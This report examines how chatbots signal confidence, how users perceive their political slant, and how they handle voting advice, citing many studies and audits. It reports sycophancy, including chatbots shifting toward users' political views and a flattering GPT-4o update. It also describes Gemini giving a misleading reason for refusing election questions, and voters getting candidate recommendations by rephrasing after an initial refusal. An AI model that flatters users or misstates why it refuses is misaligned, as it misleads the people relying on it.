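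Rathi and colleagues found that GPT-4o hedged far more in Japanese than in English, as Japanese speakers do. But the same bilingual people were more willing to rely on a hedged answer in Japanese, so the extra hedging gave them little protection. Developers therefore can't assume that a phrase that works in English will have the same effect when translated. The study did not test Spanish, in which the ISD audit found chatbots less accurate about American voting rules.

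Most chatbot answers contain no expression of confidence unless the user asks for one. Rathi and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied on plain statements even more than on emphatic ones. "The deadline is October 5" may therefore inspire more trust than "I'm certain the deadline is October 5".

### Six designs for a chatbot's answer

Labels outside the text might be clearer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, compared several designs in an experiment with 5,151 American chatbot users. Each person saw a screenshot of one conversation, about a houseplant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. The chatbot's answer was right for some people and wrong for others, and it came with one of the following:

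- no indicator
- a "high confidence" or "low confidence" label
- the same information in a more prominent speech bubble
- a confidence percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons showing the answer's sources
- source icons and matching language, such as "Plant experts agree" or a suggestion to double-check.

The researchers assigned high or low confidence labels regardless of whether the answer was right, so an answer giving a dangerous dose could be labeled "85%" confident. On a five-point scale, people rated the accuracy of answers with high-confidence labels at 3.77 on average and those with low-confidence labels at 3.62. The averages for right and wrong answers were also 3.77 and 3.62. The arbitrary labels therefore affected people's ratings about as much as the answers' actual accuracy did.

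The label's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If the effects of the label and of correctness add up, a label that was always correct would double the gap between right and wrong answers, from about 0.15 to 0.3 points, while one that was always backwards would remove it. Even a 0.3-point gap is modest on a five-point scale, perhaps because participants had no decision to make and saw only one conversation.

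Differences between the designs were smaller still. Plain confidence labels and source icons produced slightly more initial trust than percentages did, but most designs did not clearly differ from one another or from no indicator. Higher trust would not by itself have been an improvement, since indicators are also meant to lower trust in wrong answers. Once participants learned whether the answer was right, the design no longer had a detectable effect on trust. On average, trust then fell by 1.4 points if the answer was wrong and rose by only 0.5 if it was right.

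In earlier interviews with eight young chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that people disagreed about what a confidence figure like 85% meant. Some took it as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already checked, "So I wouldn't need to do that." Someone who reads the label this way has no reason to check an answer that has a 15% chance of being wrong.

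The researchers suggest erring on the side of low confidence because a confident mistake does more damage. But in an experiment they cite, highlighting the uncertain parts of answers led people to reject more correct answers, even though it reduced overreliance.

### Where the estimate comes from

A confidence label is only as good as the estimate behind it. One way to improve the estimate is to correct it against questions whose answers are known. Yeh, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration*, developed a method that does this in four steps:

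1. Estimate how confident an answer sounds to readers.
2. Use test questions to find out how often answers that sound this confident are right.
3. Look up phrases that express the corrected level of confidence.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with them.

For example, if answers that sound 90% certain are right only 70% of the time, the method would replace "definitely" with something closer to "probably". It reduced calibration error by up to 58% on the same kind of questions used for the correction. Language models judged how confident the answers sounded, so human readers might benefit less.

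To use this method for voting questions, a developer would need many of them with checked answers, like the ISD's answer key, and would have to keep the answers up to date. The method would probably still miss the hardest cases. When models in the ISD audit gave Arizona's outdated deadline for fixing a mail ballot, their confidence may well have been high, because the deadline had once been correct and many pages probably still gave it. Another common way to estimate confidence, checking whether a model gives the same answer each time, would not catch an error that the model repeats consistently.

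### How often current models guess

The simplest way for a chatbot to express doubt is to decline to answer. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed the *AA-Omniscience* test to measure whether models do this. It asks difficult factual questions on subjects such as law, health and business, and deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining. Artificial Analysis, the company behind the test, defines the "hallucination rate" in *AA-Omniscience v1.1* as wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not correct, a total that also includes partial answers and refusals. The rate shows how often a model guesses when it lacks the correct answer.

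| Model | Developer | Date of result (2026) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | April | 86% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | September | 51% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | November | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | October | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | October | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | October | 4% |

The first two rates come from announcements by Artificial Analysis in April and September 2026. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the rate for Claude, and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the rate for GPT-6.2 Astra. In October the company removed questions that had become too easy, so earlier and later rates are not strictly comparable.

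These hallucination rates measure how often a model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a correct one, so they differ from error rates across all questions. GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 86% of the other 43%, or about 37% of all questions. An equally accurate model with an 11% hallucination rate would be wrong on only about 5% of all questions, and users could trust the answers it did give much more.

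The rates also don't predict how well a chatbot answers questions about voting. GPT-5.5 has a high rate on AA-Omniscience, which tests what a model can recall, but it came first in the ISD audit, where it could search the web and the questions were much more ordinary. Its high rate does suggest that it will probably answer anyway when a search fails.

Companies also use the same term for different measurements. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), OpenAI first published a hallucination rate of 4.2% for GPT-6 Astra and changed it to 2% the same day. OpenAI said it had made fixes so the figures would reflect its best estimate of the model's performance. Artificial Analysis's rate of 51% for the same model clearly measures something else. A user who saw 2% or 51% beside an answer couldn't tell what the number meant.

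### A warning before a political conversation

General disclaimers, such as a note that AI can make mistakes, do not require an estimate of confidence because they are the same for every answer. They therefore cannot help users tell a correct polling place from a wrong one. A disclaimer might still make people more careful, particularly if they see it before the conversation rather than below a long answer.

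Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of this kind in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Participants gave their views on a political issue, talked with a chatbot that usually argued against them, and then gave their views again. In the first experiment, GPT-4.1 discussed housing policy. In the second, Grok 4.5 discussed one of 15 issues, such as the minimum wage or the death penalty.

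Before the conversation, some participants read a short warning that language models can sound confident without being accurate or balanced, can be prompted to persuade or manipulate, and may emphasize one side of an issue. In the second experiment, a third group also learned which side the chatbot would take.

Orchinik and Rand estimate that the warnings cut the change in people's views by 48%, plus or minus about 11 percentage points. But the size of the effect depends on how the results are averaged. The warnings reduced the change by about 2 points on a 100-point scale, which is roughly a quarter of the 8.4-point average change among people who saw no warning. Some of that 8.4-point change may not have come from the chatbot, since people who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the second time. The warnings clearly helped people resist persuasion, but it is less certain that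 they cut the change by about half.

The experiments do not establish whether the warning made people more discerning. Stated trust in generative AI fell by only 0.8 points out of 100 more than it did without a warning, which could easily be due to chance, so the warning does not seem to have made people suspicious of AI in general. But every chatbot in the experiments was set up to persuade, so the researchers could not test whether people who saw a warning still accepted good information from a chatbot that wasn't.

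Warning participants which side the chatbot would take worked no better than giving them a general warning. If the warnings worked by helping people notice one-sided arguments, the specific warning should have worked better. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest difference, but the results look more like general resistance within the conversation than better judgment of each claim. To test this, researchers would need to give the same warning to people talking with accurate and misleading chatbots, and check whether it reduced belief in false claims more than in true ones.

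### Why political judgments have no accuracy score

Every measure of calibration compares confidence with whether the answer was right. A chatbot's answer about the current federal minimum wage can be checked, so its confidence can be scored. But when a user asks whether Congress *should* raise the minimum wage, there is no agreed answer to check against. People who agree on the facts may still disagree about how to weigh higher pay for some workers against possible job losses for others.

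How many jobs a higher minimum wage would eliminate is a factual question, but economists' estimates differ. A chatbot could show the range of estimates instead of a single confidence figure. It could also label the factual claims in its answer separately. A high score for those claims would not make the conclusion correct, though users might well assume it did.

Other percentages can look like accuracy scores for a political judgment. For example, a 72% match in a voting advice application measures agreement with a party, not whether the party is right. A model that recommended the same party in 95 of 100 attempts would be 95% consistent. Consistent answers to a factual question are some evidence that the model isn't guessing, but a consistent voting recommendation may only show that the model has a stable political leaning.

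## What happens when users think a chatbot takes sides

Political judgments have no accuracy score, so users may judge a chatbot by whose side it seems to be on. In the United States, they hear reasons for suspicion from both parties. President Trump calls AI "woke" and has issued an order to keep "woke AI" out of the federal government. Democrats worry about technology companies' growing closeness to Trump, according to Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) told some people that ChatGPT was biased against their party. These people were harder to talk out of mistaken beliefs about the economy than people who had not been told this, although the chatbot had the same instructions to be truthful with both groups.

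### A warning that ChatGPT favors the other party

Between December 17, 2025, and January 4, 2026, the researchers asked Americans on Prolific about six claims that most academic economists reject:

- the federal government should cut spending when money is short, as a household does
- rent control improves the amount and quality of affordable housing
- every job an immigrant takes is one less for a citizen
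- trade deficits are bad because factories shrink and jobs leave
- tax cuts pay for themselves
- buying American-made products makes the country wealthier.

Of those who answered, 93% agreed at least moderately with one or more of the claims. The 2,144 people in the final sample each had a conversation with GPT-4.1 about one claim they believed, in which the model replied three times. The researchers told the model to argue for the economists' view as persuasively as it could without inventing evidence.

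Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw a blank waiting screen. Another quarter read a general warning that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced. The rest read a light or heavy version of a partisan warning. The light version stated that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the other party, which could subtly bias it against the participant's side. The heavy version added facts and a photograph of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

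Republicans who got the heavy version read that Altman had once compared Trump to Hitler and had donated $200,000 to help reelect President Biden. They also saw him pictured with the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. Democrats read that he had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and criticized their party, and they saw him pictured with Trump. The statements were true and the photographs were real, so the researchers could make the same chatbot look hostile to either party without lying.

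### How much the warnings changed

Participants rated their agreement with the claim from 0 to 4 before and after the conversation. The figure for the general warning comes from the tables in an earlier version of the paper, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026).

| Screen before the conversation | Average fall in agreement with the claim | Reduction compared with the blank screen |
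|---|---|---|
| Blank | 1.20 points | |
| General warning | about 1.17 points | about 2%, easily due to chance |
| Light partisan warning | 0.93 points | 23% |
| Heavy partisan warning | 0.86 points | 28% |

Among people who had held their belief strongly, 34.4% gave it up completely after a blank screen and 22.1% after the heavy warning.

The researchers report several other effects as *d*, which allows comparisons between questions with different scales:

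*d* = (average with the warning − average without it) ÷ standard deviation.

After the conversation, people who had seen the heavy warning agreed with the claim 0.34 points more than those who had seen a blank screen. The standard deviation, which measures how widely people's answers are spread, was about 1.5 points, so *d* was about 0.22.

The heavy warning lowered ratings of the chatbot's persuasiveness (*d* = −0.31), people's willingness to use AI again to challenge their opinions (−0.20) and their general trust in chatbots to give reliable information (−0.10). If answers follow a bell curve, a random person from the heavy-warning group would rate the chatbot less persuasive than a random person from the blank-screen group about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if the warning had no effect. The figure for general trust is 53%, so trust hardly changed, even though people changed their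 minds considerably less. A poll that measured only trust in AI would therefore have missed most of the warning's effect.

These results seem to contradict Orchinik and Rand's experiments, in which a general warning worked and telling people which side the chatbot would take had no further effect. The wording may explain the difference. Orchinik and Rand's general warning mentioned manipulation, whereas DiGiuseppe and Robison's partly reassured people that developers aim for balance. Learning which side of an issue a chatbot will argue is also different from learning that it is biased against your party. People may respond mainly to signs of bad intentions, which Mayer and colleagues would call a lack of benevolence.

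### Rejecting a correction that is right

The partisan warnings contained nothing about rent control or tax cuts, so they didn't help people judge whether the chatbot's arguments on those subjects were sound. If the correction was right, people who resisted it because of the warning relied too little on the chatbot. Even the heavy warning left almost three-quarters of the chatbot's effect, however, so people were still far from ignoring it.

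DiGiuseppe and Robison had a language model compare pairs of transcripts to see how people resisted. People who had seen the heavy warning wrote more and argued back more, and they showed little sign of dismissing the chatbot outright. The researchers suggest that the warning led people to reason in defense of their party. However, they found no significant difference in the effects among committed partisans or on claims that the participant's own party tends to make, where one might expect stronger effects if that were so. People may simply argue more with anyone whose motives they suspect.

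Some of the corrections were also debatable. The claim about household budgets is partly about what the government *should* do, and a person can reject the economists' advice without getting a fact wrong.

Wariness is sometimes justified, too. *Just a few chats with a biased AI* (Petrova, 2025) describes research in which politically biased chatbots swayed users of either party after a few exchanges. DiGiuseppe and Robison's chatbot always argued for the consensus view, so we can't tell from their experiment whether the same warning would protect people from a chatbot arguing for a falsehood. They also tested only one short conversation, right after the warning. In ordinary life, people may forget a warning they heard weeks ago, or hear it so often that it has a larger effect.

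### Who sees a slant

Most participants who saw no warning did not have strong opinions about ChatGPT's politics. But many people see a slant when they read answers specifically to judge it. The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall had 10,007 Americans compare anonymized answers from 24 models on 30 political topics. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025) reports that in 180,126 evaluations, Republicans and Democrats agreed that nearly all the models favored Democratic views.

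*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did. People perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's, which they rated the least slanted. In a later round, described in *AI's Political Architecture*, Democrats saw a left-wing slant in three of five major models, and people rated Grok the furthest left, even though its owner, Elon Musk, has campaigned against "woke" AI. Raters did not see which model wrote each answer, so they could not judge Grok by Musk's reputation. Grok's actual users know who owns it and might judge the same answers differently.

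People in both parties perceived a slant, so Republican suspicion alone can't easily explain it. But the gap between the parties shows that perceived slant depends partly on the reader, as it did among the German users of the Saarland chatbot.

The researchers also told models to answer neutrally. On the death penalty, an answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba had supported abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence. A neutral answer from a Google model included strong arguments on both sides and noted that states remain divided. People saw less slant in the neutral answers, trusted them more and were more willing to consider using the model. The drop in perceived slant was largest among Republicans. The questions were mostly about values, so the result may not extend to disputes about facts. Hall told Harrison that neutrality is "not a panacea", since an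 answer can seem neutral and be wrong, or be correct and seem biased.

Political differences in trust also have causes other than slant. Chen, Deng and Ahmed (2026) found in *Trust in ChatGPT for political information consumption* that frequent ChatGPT users trusted it more for political information, while people who saw language models as a threat trusted it less. The link between perceived threat and lower trust was stronger among liberals than among conservatives, so liberals may distrust a chatbot even if they don't think it leans right. These are associations, so it is unclear whether using ChatGPT builds trust or people who already trust it use it more.

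### Measured bias depends on the test

Researchers measure perceived slant by asking readers to rate answers. They can also measure bias without these ratings by grading answers against a fixed standard, such as whether they include arguments from both sides. The *Washington Post* graded six models this way, and *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) summarized the analysis in July. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, 80% of GPT-5.5's answers contained only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides 93% of the time.

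The *Post* had told the models to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias?* reports that, in a rerun of the test with two of the models, the results changed dramatically as the author removed these restrictions.

| Version of the test | GPT-5.5: only left-leaning arguments | Claude Opus 4.8: only left-leaning arguments |
|---|---|---|
| The *Post*'s result | 80% | 43.3% |
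| Rerun without the word limit | 62% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any of the writing instructions | 34% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should conquer new territories for their resources. The *Post* had counted "yes" as the right-leaning answer, though most Republicans would probably disagree. The final version kept only questions on which at least 30% of each party supported the answer attributed to it.

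GPT-5.5 is still not neutral. In the final version, 81.1% of its answers included arguments from both sides, but 72.6% showed at least some preference for the left. A headline could accurately describe the same answers as mostly balanced or mostly left-leaning.

Language models graded the answers in the rerun, and the choice of grader also affects the results. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that two AI graders applied the same test of even-handedness differently. One put more weight on whether both sides got equally detailed and persuasive treatment. *AI's Political Architecture* adds that AI ratings of slant frequently differ from those of ordinary Americans. Companies also choose what to test, and OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* leaves out behavior tied to web search, although a chatbot's choice of sources can slant an answer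 too.

### Bias, slant and disagreement

Users who complain that a chatbot is biased may be right, or they may be reacting to an answer they dislike.

| | What is compared | What researchers need |
|---|---|---|
| Measured bias | Many answers with a fixed standard of fairness | Questions from across the political spectrum and a grading rule |
| Perceived slant | An answer with the reader's idea of the political middle | Readers' ratings |
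| Disagreement | An answer with the reader's own opinion | Readers' opinions, recorded beforehand |

Suppose a tenant who supports rent control asks a chatbot about it, and the chatbot replies that most economists think rent control reduces the supply of housing. The answer conflicts with the tenant's view, and the tenant may think it leans right. But a single answer can't show that the chatbot is biased. To find out, someone would have to check whether it is as direct about claims popular on the right, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves.

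People seem to take disagreement as a sign of bias. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al.) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on four political topics. Participants saw chatbots that validated their beliefs as unbiased and chatbots that challenged them as highly biased. Yet the validating chatbots made participants' opinions more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts.

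Other experiments had similar results. *Artificial Ideologies* describes one in which 483 people used an assistant that either presented itself as neutral or shared their views on politics, race or gender. They judged the assistant that shared their views to be more objective. *When AI is (not) in your camp* reports five studies with 3,293 people in the United States and Germany, in which conservatives trusted conservative chatbots more and liberals trusted liberal ones more.

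This complicates one of Hall's more hopeful findings, that Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest quality ratings to answers without a slant. If people see answers they agree with as unslanted, part of that preference may be for agreement. But that tendency can't easily explain why trust rose with the neutrality instruction, because there the researchers changed the answers themselves.

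### A chatbot that breaks with its party

*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) separated the effect of disagreement from that of party loyalty. In September 2025, 1,983 Democrats and Republicans wrote down their position on an issue they cared about, such as immigration or abortion, and discussed it with GPT-4.1. The chatbot spoke as a member of the participant's own party or the other one, and it either agreed or disagreed with the participant. The researchers then measured trust in AI. The table shows how much lower trust was in the other groups than among participants whose chatbot spoke as a member of their own party and agreed with them.

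| The chatbot spoke as a member of | It agreed | It disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| The participant's party | 0 (baseline) | −0.50 |
| The other party | −0.45 | −0.26 |

Participants trusted a chatbot least when it was from their own party and disagreed with them. Trust was almost as low when a chatbot from the other party agreed with them, and higher when that chatbot disagreed. People seem to have lost trust mainly when the chatbot's opinion didn't fit its party, rather than whenever it disagreed with them.

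Part of the reason may be that, before the conversation, the researchers had asked participants whether they trusted AI to represent someone's views fairly and accurately. If participants had that question in mind afterwards, a "Republican" who sounded like a Democrat would have looked like a bad imitation. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so it needs repeating.

Satisfaction with the conversation followed disagreement much more closely. On a five-point scale, it was 0.80 points below the baseline when the participant's own side disagreed and 0.71 below when the other side did, but only 0.28 below when the other side agreed. Satisfaction with a political conversation is therefore a poor guide to trust in the AI afterwards.

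The chatbots that broke with their party were the least trusted, but they also reduced participants' hostility toward the other party relative to their own. This effect had faded a month later. Ordinary chatbots don't claim to belong to a party, so the experiment is most relevant to products with an open political identity, such as the conservative chatbot Gab AI.

### Whether trust won by agreement is worth having

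A chatbot's agreement with a user can be useful evidence if the chatbot reaches its answers independently. Suppose a user answers 60 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly and a chatbot answers 80 of them correctly, with its mistakes unrelated to the user's.

| | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|
| User right | 48 | 12 |
| User wrong | 32 | 8 |

The user and the chatbot agree on 56 questions and are both right on 48 of those (86%), so the user has good reason to feel more confident about the answers they share. They disagree on the other 44, and the chatbot is right on 32 of those (73%). A user who trusts the chatbot only when it agrees with them will reject all 32 and end up with the same 60 correct beliefs as before, instead of the 80 they would have had by accepting every answer.

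If the chatbot simply repeats the user's opinions, its agreement is no evidence that those opinions are right. Suppose a user is wrong about 40 of 100 questions. The chatbot agrees with the user on all 100, and the user is still wrong about 40 but probably more confident.

*AI Pandering* (2026) reports an audit in which language models posed as users with different politics and talked to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The chatbots moved toward the users' initial views in 60% to 90% of conversations, even though they weren't told the users' ideology. They also expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts depending on who seemed to be asking.

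The effect may be weaker when real people talk about everyday things. Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of chatbot conversations from 38 American students, then had models write new explanations of politics with those conversations as context. The explanations reflected students' views more closely only when the model had correctly inferred those views. GPT-4.1 Mini was at least roughly right about the views of 71% of the students, and Claude Sonnet 4 about those of 45%. Users who never mention politics may therefore get more independent answers, though they can't be sure what a chatbot has inferred from their other questions.

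Companies have a commercial reason not to make chatbots less agreeable. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), participants rated their trust in an "objective" version of an assistant at 3.73 on average, compared with 4.26 for the ordinary version. Making the assistant more flattering than usual did not raise trust. Ordinary assistants may already be about as agreeable as users want, or participants may have disliked the objective version's manner, since they also found it less respectful. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* reports a similar conflict outside politics. Flattering models left people more convinced that they were right in personal disputes and less willing to make amends, yet people trusted and preferred these models.

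Trusting a like-minded chatbot makes more sense when the question is about values. A voter who cares most about the environment may reasonably want advice from a system that gives the environment the same weight, and Mayer and colleagues' idea of integrity includes having principles the trusting person accepts. But shared values don't make a chatbot more accurate about a registration deadline or a candidate's voting record. People may still trust it on such questions, especially when they know little about the subject. In one of the studies in *When AI is (not) in your camp*, a chatbot's recommendations influenced real donations among participants who didn't know the charity.

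DiGiuseppe and Robison's participants learned less from a chatbot they saw as hostile. Giving each party its own chatbot might prevent this, but each side would then be more likely to hear only what it already believes. A chatbot might instead earn trust by showing users that it corrects popular mistakes on both sides. DiGiuseppe and Robison's six claims would suit a test of this because they don't all favor one party. But each person in their experiment discussed only one claim, so a Republican whom the chatbot corrected on tax cuts never saw it correct a Democrat on rent control.

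## Chatbots that refuse, stay balanced or name a candidate

When a voter asks "Whom should I vote for?", a chatbot can refuse, send the voter to an official source, describe the candidates without choosing, or recommend one. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish rules that favor balanced answers. Yet during the 2026 midterms, some voters whose question ChatGPT or Claude had first declined got a recommendation by rephrasing it. In Pew's October survey, about 3% of American adults wanted a chatbot's suggestions on how to decide, but that is enough to matter in a close race.

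### Four replies to one question

Suppose two candidates are running for mayor. Rivera would raise the property tax to add bus routes, and Cole would freeze the tax and repair roads. A voter who takes the bus to work asks a chatbot which one to vote for.

| Reply | Example | What the voter can do next | What the voter still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't help with voting decisions." | Rephrase the question or look elsewhere | Any information, or a reason for the refusal |
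| Referral | "I can't recommend a candidate. The county election office lists everyone on your ballot." | Confirm who is running and how to vote | A comparison of the candidates |
| Balanced answer | "Rivera would raise the property tax to add bus routes. Cole would freeze it and repair roads." | Weigh better buses against lower taxes | A way to tell what the summary left out |
| Recommendation | "Vote for Rivera. You take the bus, and Rivera would add routes." | Vote, or question the reason | The case for Cole |

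A refusal gives the voter neither information nor a next step. A referral to an election office offers a next step, but for a different question. The office has the final word on deadlines and polling places, but it won't tell voters which candidate suits them.

A balanced answer can still give the voter some direction, for example by adding that the choice depends on whether they would pay more tax for better buses. That is close to a recommendation, because this voter has mentioned taking the bus. But the voter still decides how much buses matter compared with taxes, while the recommendation is based on an assumption about that.

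### The Dutch test of voting advice

About a week before the Dutch general election of October 29, 2025, the country's data protection authority warned people not to ask chatbots for voting advice. It based the warning on a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and the French chatbot Le Chat for voting advice, using 200 typical voter profiles for each party in parliament (Paternoster and Nilsson-Julien, 2025, *Fact check*).

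*AP warns* (2025), a press release from Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reports that one of the same two parties came first in over 56% of cases, and in over 80% for one of the chatbots. The far-right PVV came first in about 30% of cases and the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA in about 25%, according to Dutch News' *Chatbots make “unreliable” voting aids, privacy watchdog warns* (2025).

The authority used the same number of profiles for every party, so the popularity of these two can't justify the result. If the test covered all 15 parties that had won seats at the previous election, a tool that matched every profile to its own party would have put these two first in about 13% of cases. Some parties, including the Christian Democrats (CDA) and the farmers' party BBB, almost never came first, even when a profile matched their positions exactly.

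The chatbots in the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025) apparently distinguished left from right, but they sent most people on each side to a single party. The paper therefore slightly overstates the problem when it describes them as suggesting the two parties "regardless of what the user asks". Gemini made similar mistakes in the German test of 2026, mostly confusing parties in the same camp.

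Joost van der Burgt, who managed the Dutch project, suggested that a model picks whichever party seems a safe choice for a voter's side of the spectrum, and may not distinguish between parties with similar views. This can't be the whole explanation, because the chatbots also recommended JA21, a young right-wing party with comparatively little media coverage, surprisingly often.

Complete voter profiles make the test more orderly than most real conversations. Ordinary users may mention only one or two issues, which gives a chatbot less information, or ask follow-up questions that expose a poor match. In the test, these chatbots gave bad advice even when they had plenty of information about the voter, but the results can't show how many Dutch voters received or followed such advice.

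### How American voters got a name

The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?*, a 2026 *New York Times* article, describes two voters whose chatbots at first refused to help. One of them, Mia Taylor, a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles, sent Claude a photograph of her ballot and asked whom to vote for. When Claude declined, she asked for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for help with strategic voting. Claude then linked to voter guides and described each race. Because Taylor wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the top two in the mayoral race, Claude advised her to choose Karen Bass over Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced.

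Chris Johnson, a registered Republican in Atlanta, asked ChatGPT which candidate in Georgia's primary was the most libertarian. It resisted until he told it to go by the candidates' voting history, then suggested Brad Raffensperger for governor. Johnson found this easier than his usual reading but was "not sure that everything was correct".

Both voters ended up asking narrower questions than "Whom should I vote for?" Johnson had supplied the standard himself, so ChatGPT only had to judge who met it. That can be judged partly from the candidates' records, though someone still has to decide how much weight to give a vote on taxes relative to a vote on policing. Taylor asked a tactical question about Bass, and the answer depended on how other people were likely to vote.

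The refusals may even have helped these voters by making them spell out what they wanted. But the voters had to work out for themselves how to rephrase the question. Someone who doesn't know what to ask, a problem that came up in the Saarland study, may give up.

Other voters in the article were enthusiastic. Robert Siebelink, a California Democrat choosing among 61 candidates for governor, asked Claude who shared his values and filled out his ballot in less than half an hour. He called it the "most informed voting that I have ever done". Rikki Powers of Baltimore cut his research from about 20 hours to one, and checked some of Claude's links before voting. Neither account shows how accurate the information was, and people who regretted asking a chatbot may be less willing to tell a reporter.

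In *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, published by NPR the day before the midterms, McQue (2026) reported that chatbots were recommending candidates. In *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms*, Bernard (2026) notes that xAI had no clear election policy and cites a newspaper report that its chatbot would readily endorse candidates.

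### What the companies' rules allow

The three companies with published rules describe similar aims. OpenAI updated *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) on October 20, two weeks before the midterms. Anthropic's rules are in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), from April. Google covers political opinions in *Our approach to the Gemini app* and voting information in *How we’re supporting the 2026 U.S. midterm elections* (Richardson, 2026).

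| Company | Political opinions | How to vote | Reason the company gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Objective by default, with the user in control; no concealing facts or viewpoints to nudge people | Data from Democracy Works, with links to official sources | People should develop their own perspective |
| Anthropic | Balanced answers, with equal depth for different viewpoints | A banner linking to TurboVote, run by Democracy Works | People should reach their own conclusions |
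| Google | A range of views if someone asks for an "opinion" without sharing their own | Official data from governments and Democracy Works | Gemini should follow the user's directions |

None of the companies' election pages states whether a chatbot may name a candidate when a user asks for one. Google's *We're committed to supporting democratic processes around the world* promises neutral tools that "offer a range of perspectives when asked for an opinion", but the rules for Gemini make an exception for users who request a specific perspective. OpenAI's phrase "with the user in control" suggests a similar exception. ChatGPT may therefore have followed OpenAI's rules when it told Johnson which candidate was the most libertarian.

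Claude's advice to Taylor is harder to classify. Anthropic wants Claude to help people reach their own conclusions "rather than steer them toward a particular viewpoint". According to Fortune (2025), Claude's standing instructions also tell it to avoid *unsolicited* political opinions, but Taylor had asked for advice and chosen the goal. Whether Claude steered her by picking Bass depends on how literally one reads the rule.

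The companies also discourage their chatbots from refusing too often. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, from February 2025, encouraged thoughtful answers to politically sensitive questions, as long as the model didn't promote an agenda. Both OpenAI and Anthropic count refusals to discuss political topics as a fault when they measure bias. Bernard finds it unclear why a refusal should be a sign of bias. A refusal would show bias if a chatbot criticized one party on request but declined to criticize the other. A chatbot that declined to choose a candidate for anybody would not favor a side, but it would still score lower if the test included such requests.

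A chatbot can present both sides fairly and still endorse a candidate when someone asks it to choose, so a good score for even-handedness doesn't show what it will do in that case. Anthropic's test checks, for example, whether a model writes a long defense of one position and a single sentence for the opposing one. Anthropic reported scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. In the 2025 results that Fortune reported, xAI's Grok 4 also scored 96%.

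For questions about voting procedures, the companies mainly refer users elsewhere or use official data. Anthropic also used more than 600 prompts to test whether its models searched the web when asked about the midterms. Opus 4.7 did so 92% of the time and Sonnet 4.6 95%. The autumn audits still found errors.

### What users learn about the reasons

A chatbot's refusal can mislead users about why it refused. In 2024, Gemini answered questions about the presidential election with "I'm still learning how to answer this question" and told users to try Google Search. But Firstpost's *Google bans Gemini AI from responding to election related queries* quotes a company spokesperson as saying that Google was restricting election queries "out of an abundance of caution". A user would have concluded that Gemini lacked the ability to answer, when in fact Google had made a policy decision. In its current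 rules for Gemini, Google says it tries to be clear about why Gemini can't respond.

OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec. The April 2025 version (OpenAI, *Model Spec*, 2025) distinguishes defaults that users must override explicitly from guidelines that context alone can override. Without this distinction, a chatbot could treat a hint about someone's political views as permission to take their side. In *Intellectual freedom by design*, OpenAI explains that anyone can consult the document to see whether a strange reply is intentional. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company also pledges not to use hidden instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity.

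But a voter who gets a refusal can't tell from the reply which rule applied, or whether any did. Models also break the rules. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how well models follow such documents, gives the example of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Anyone who looked up the rule would have learned that OpenAI didn't intend the behavior, but not what caused it.

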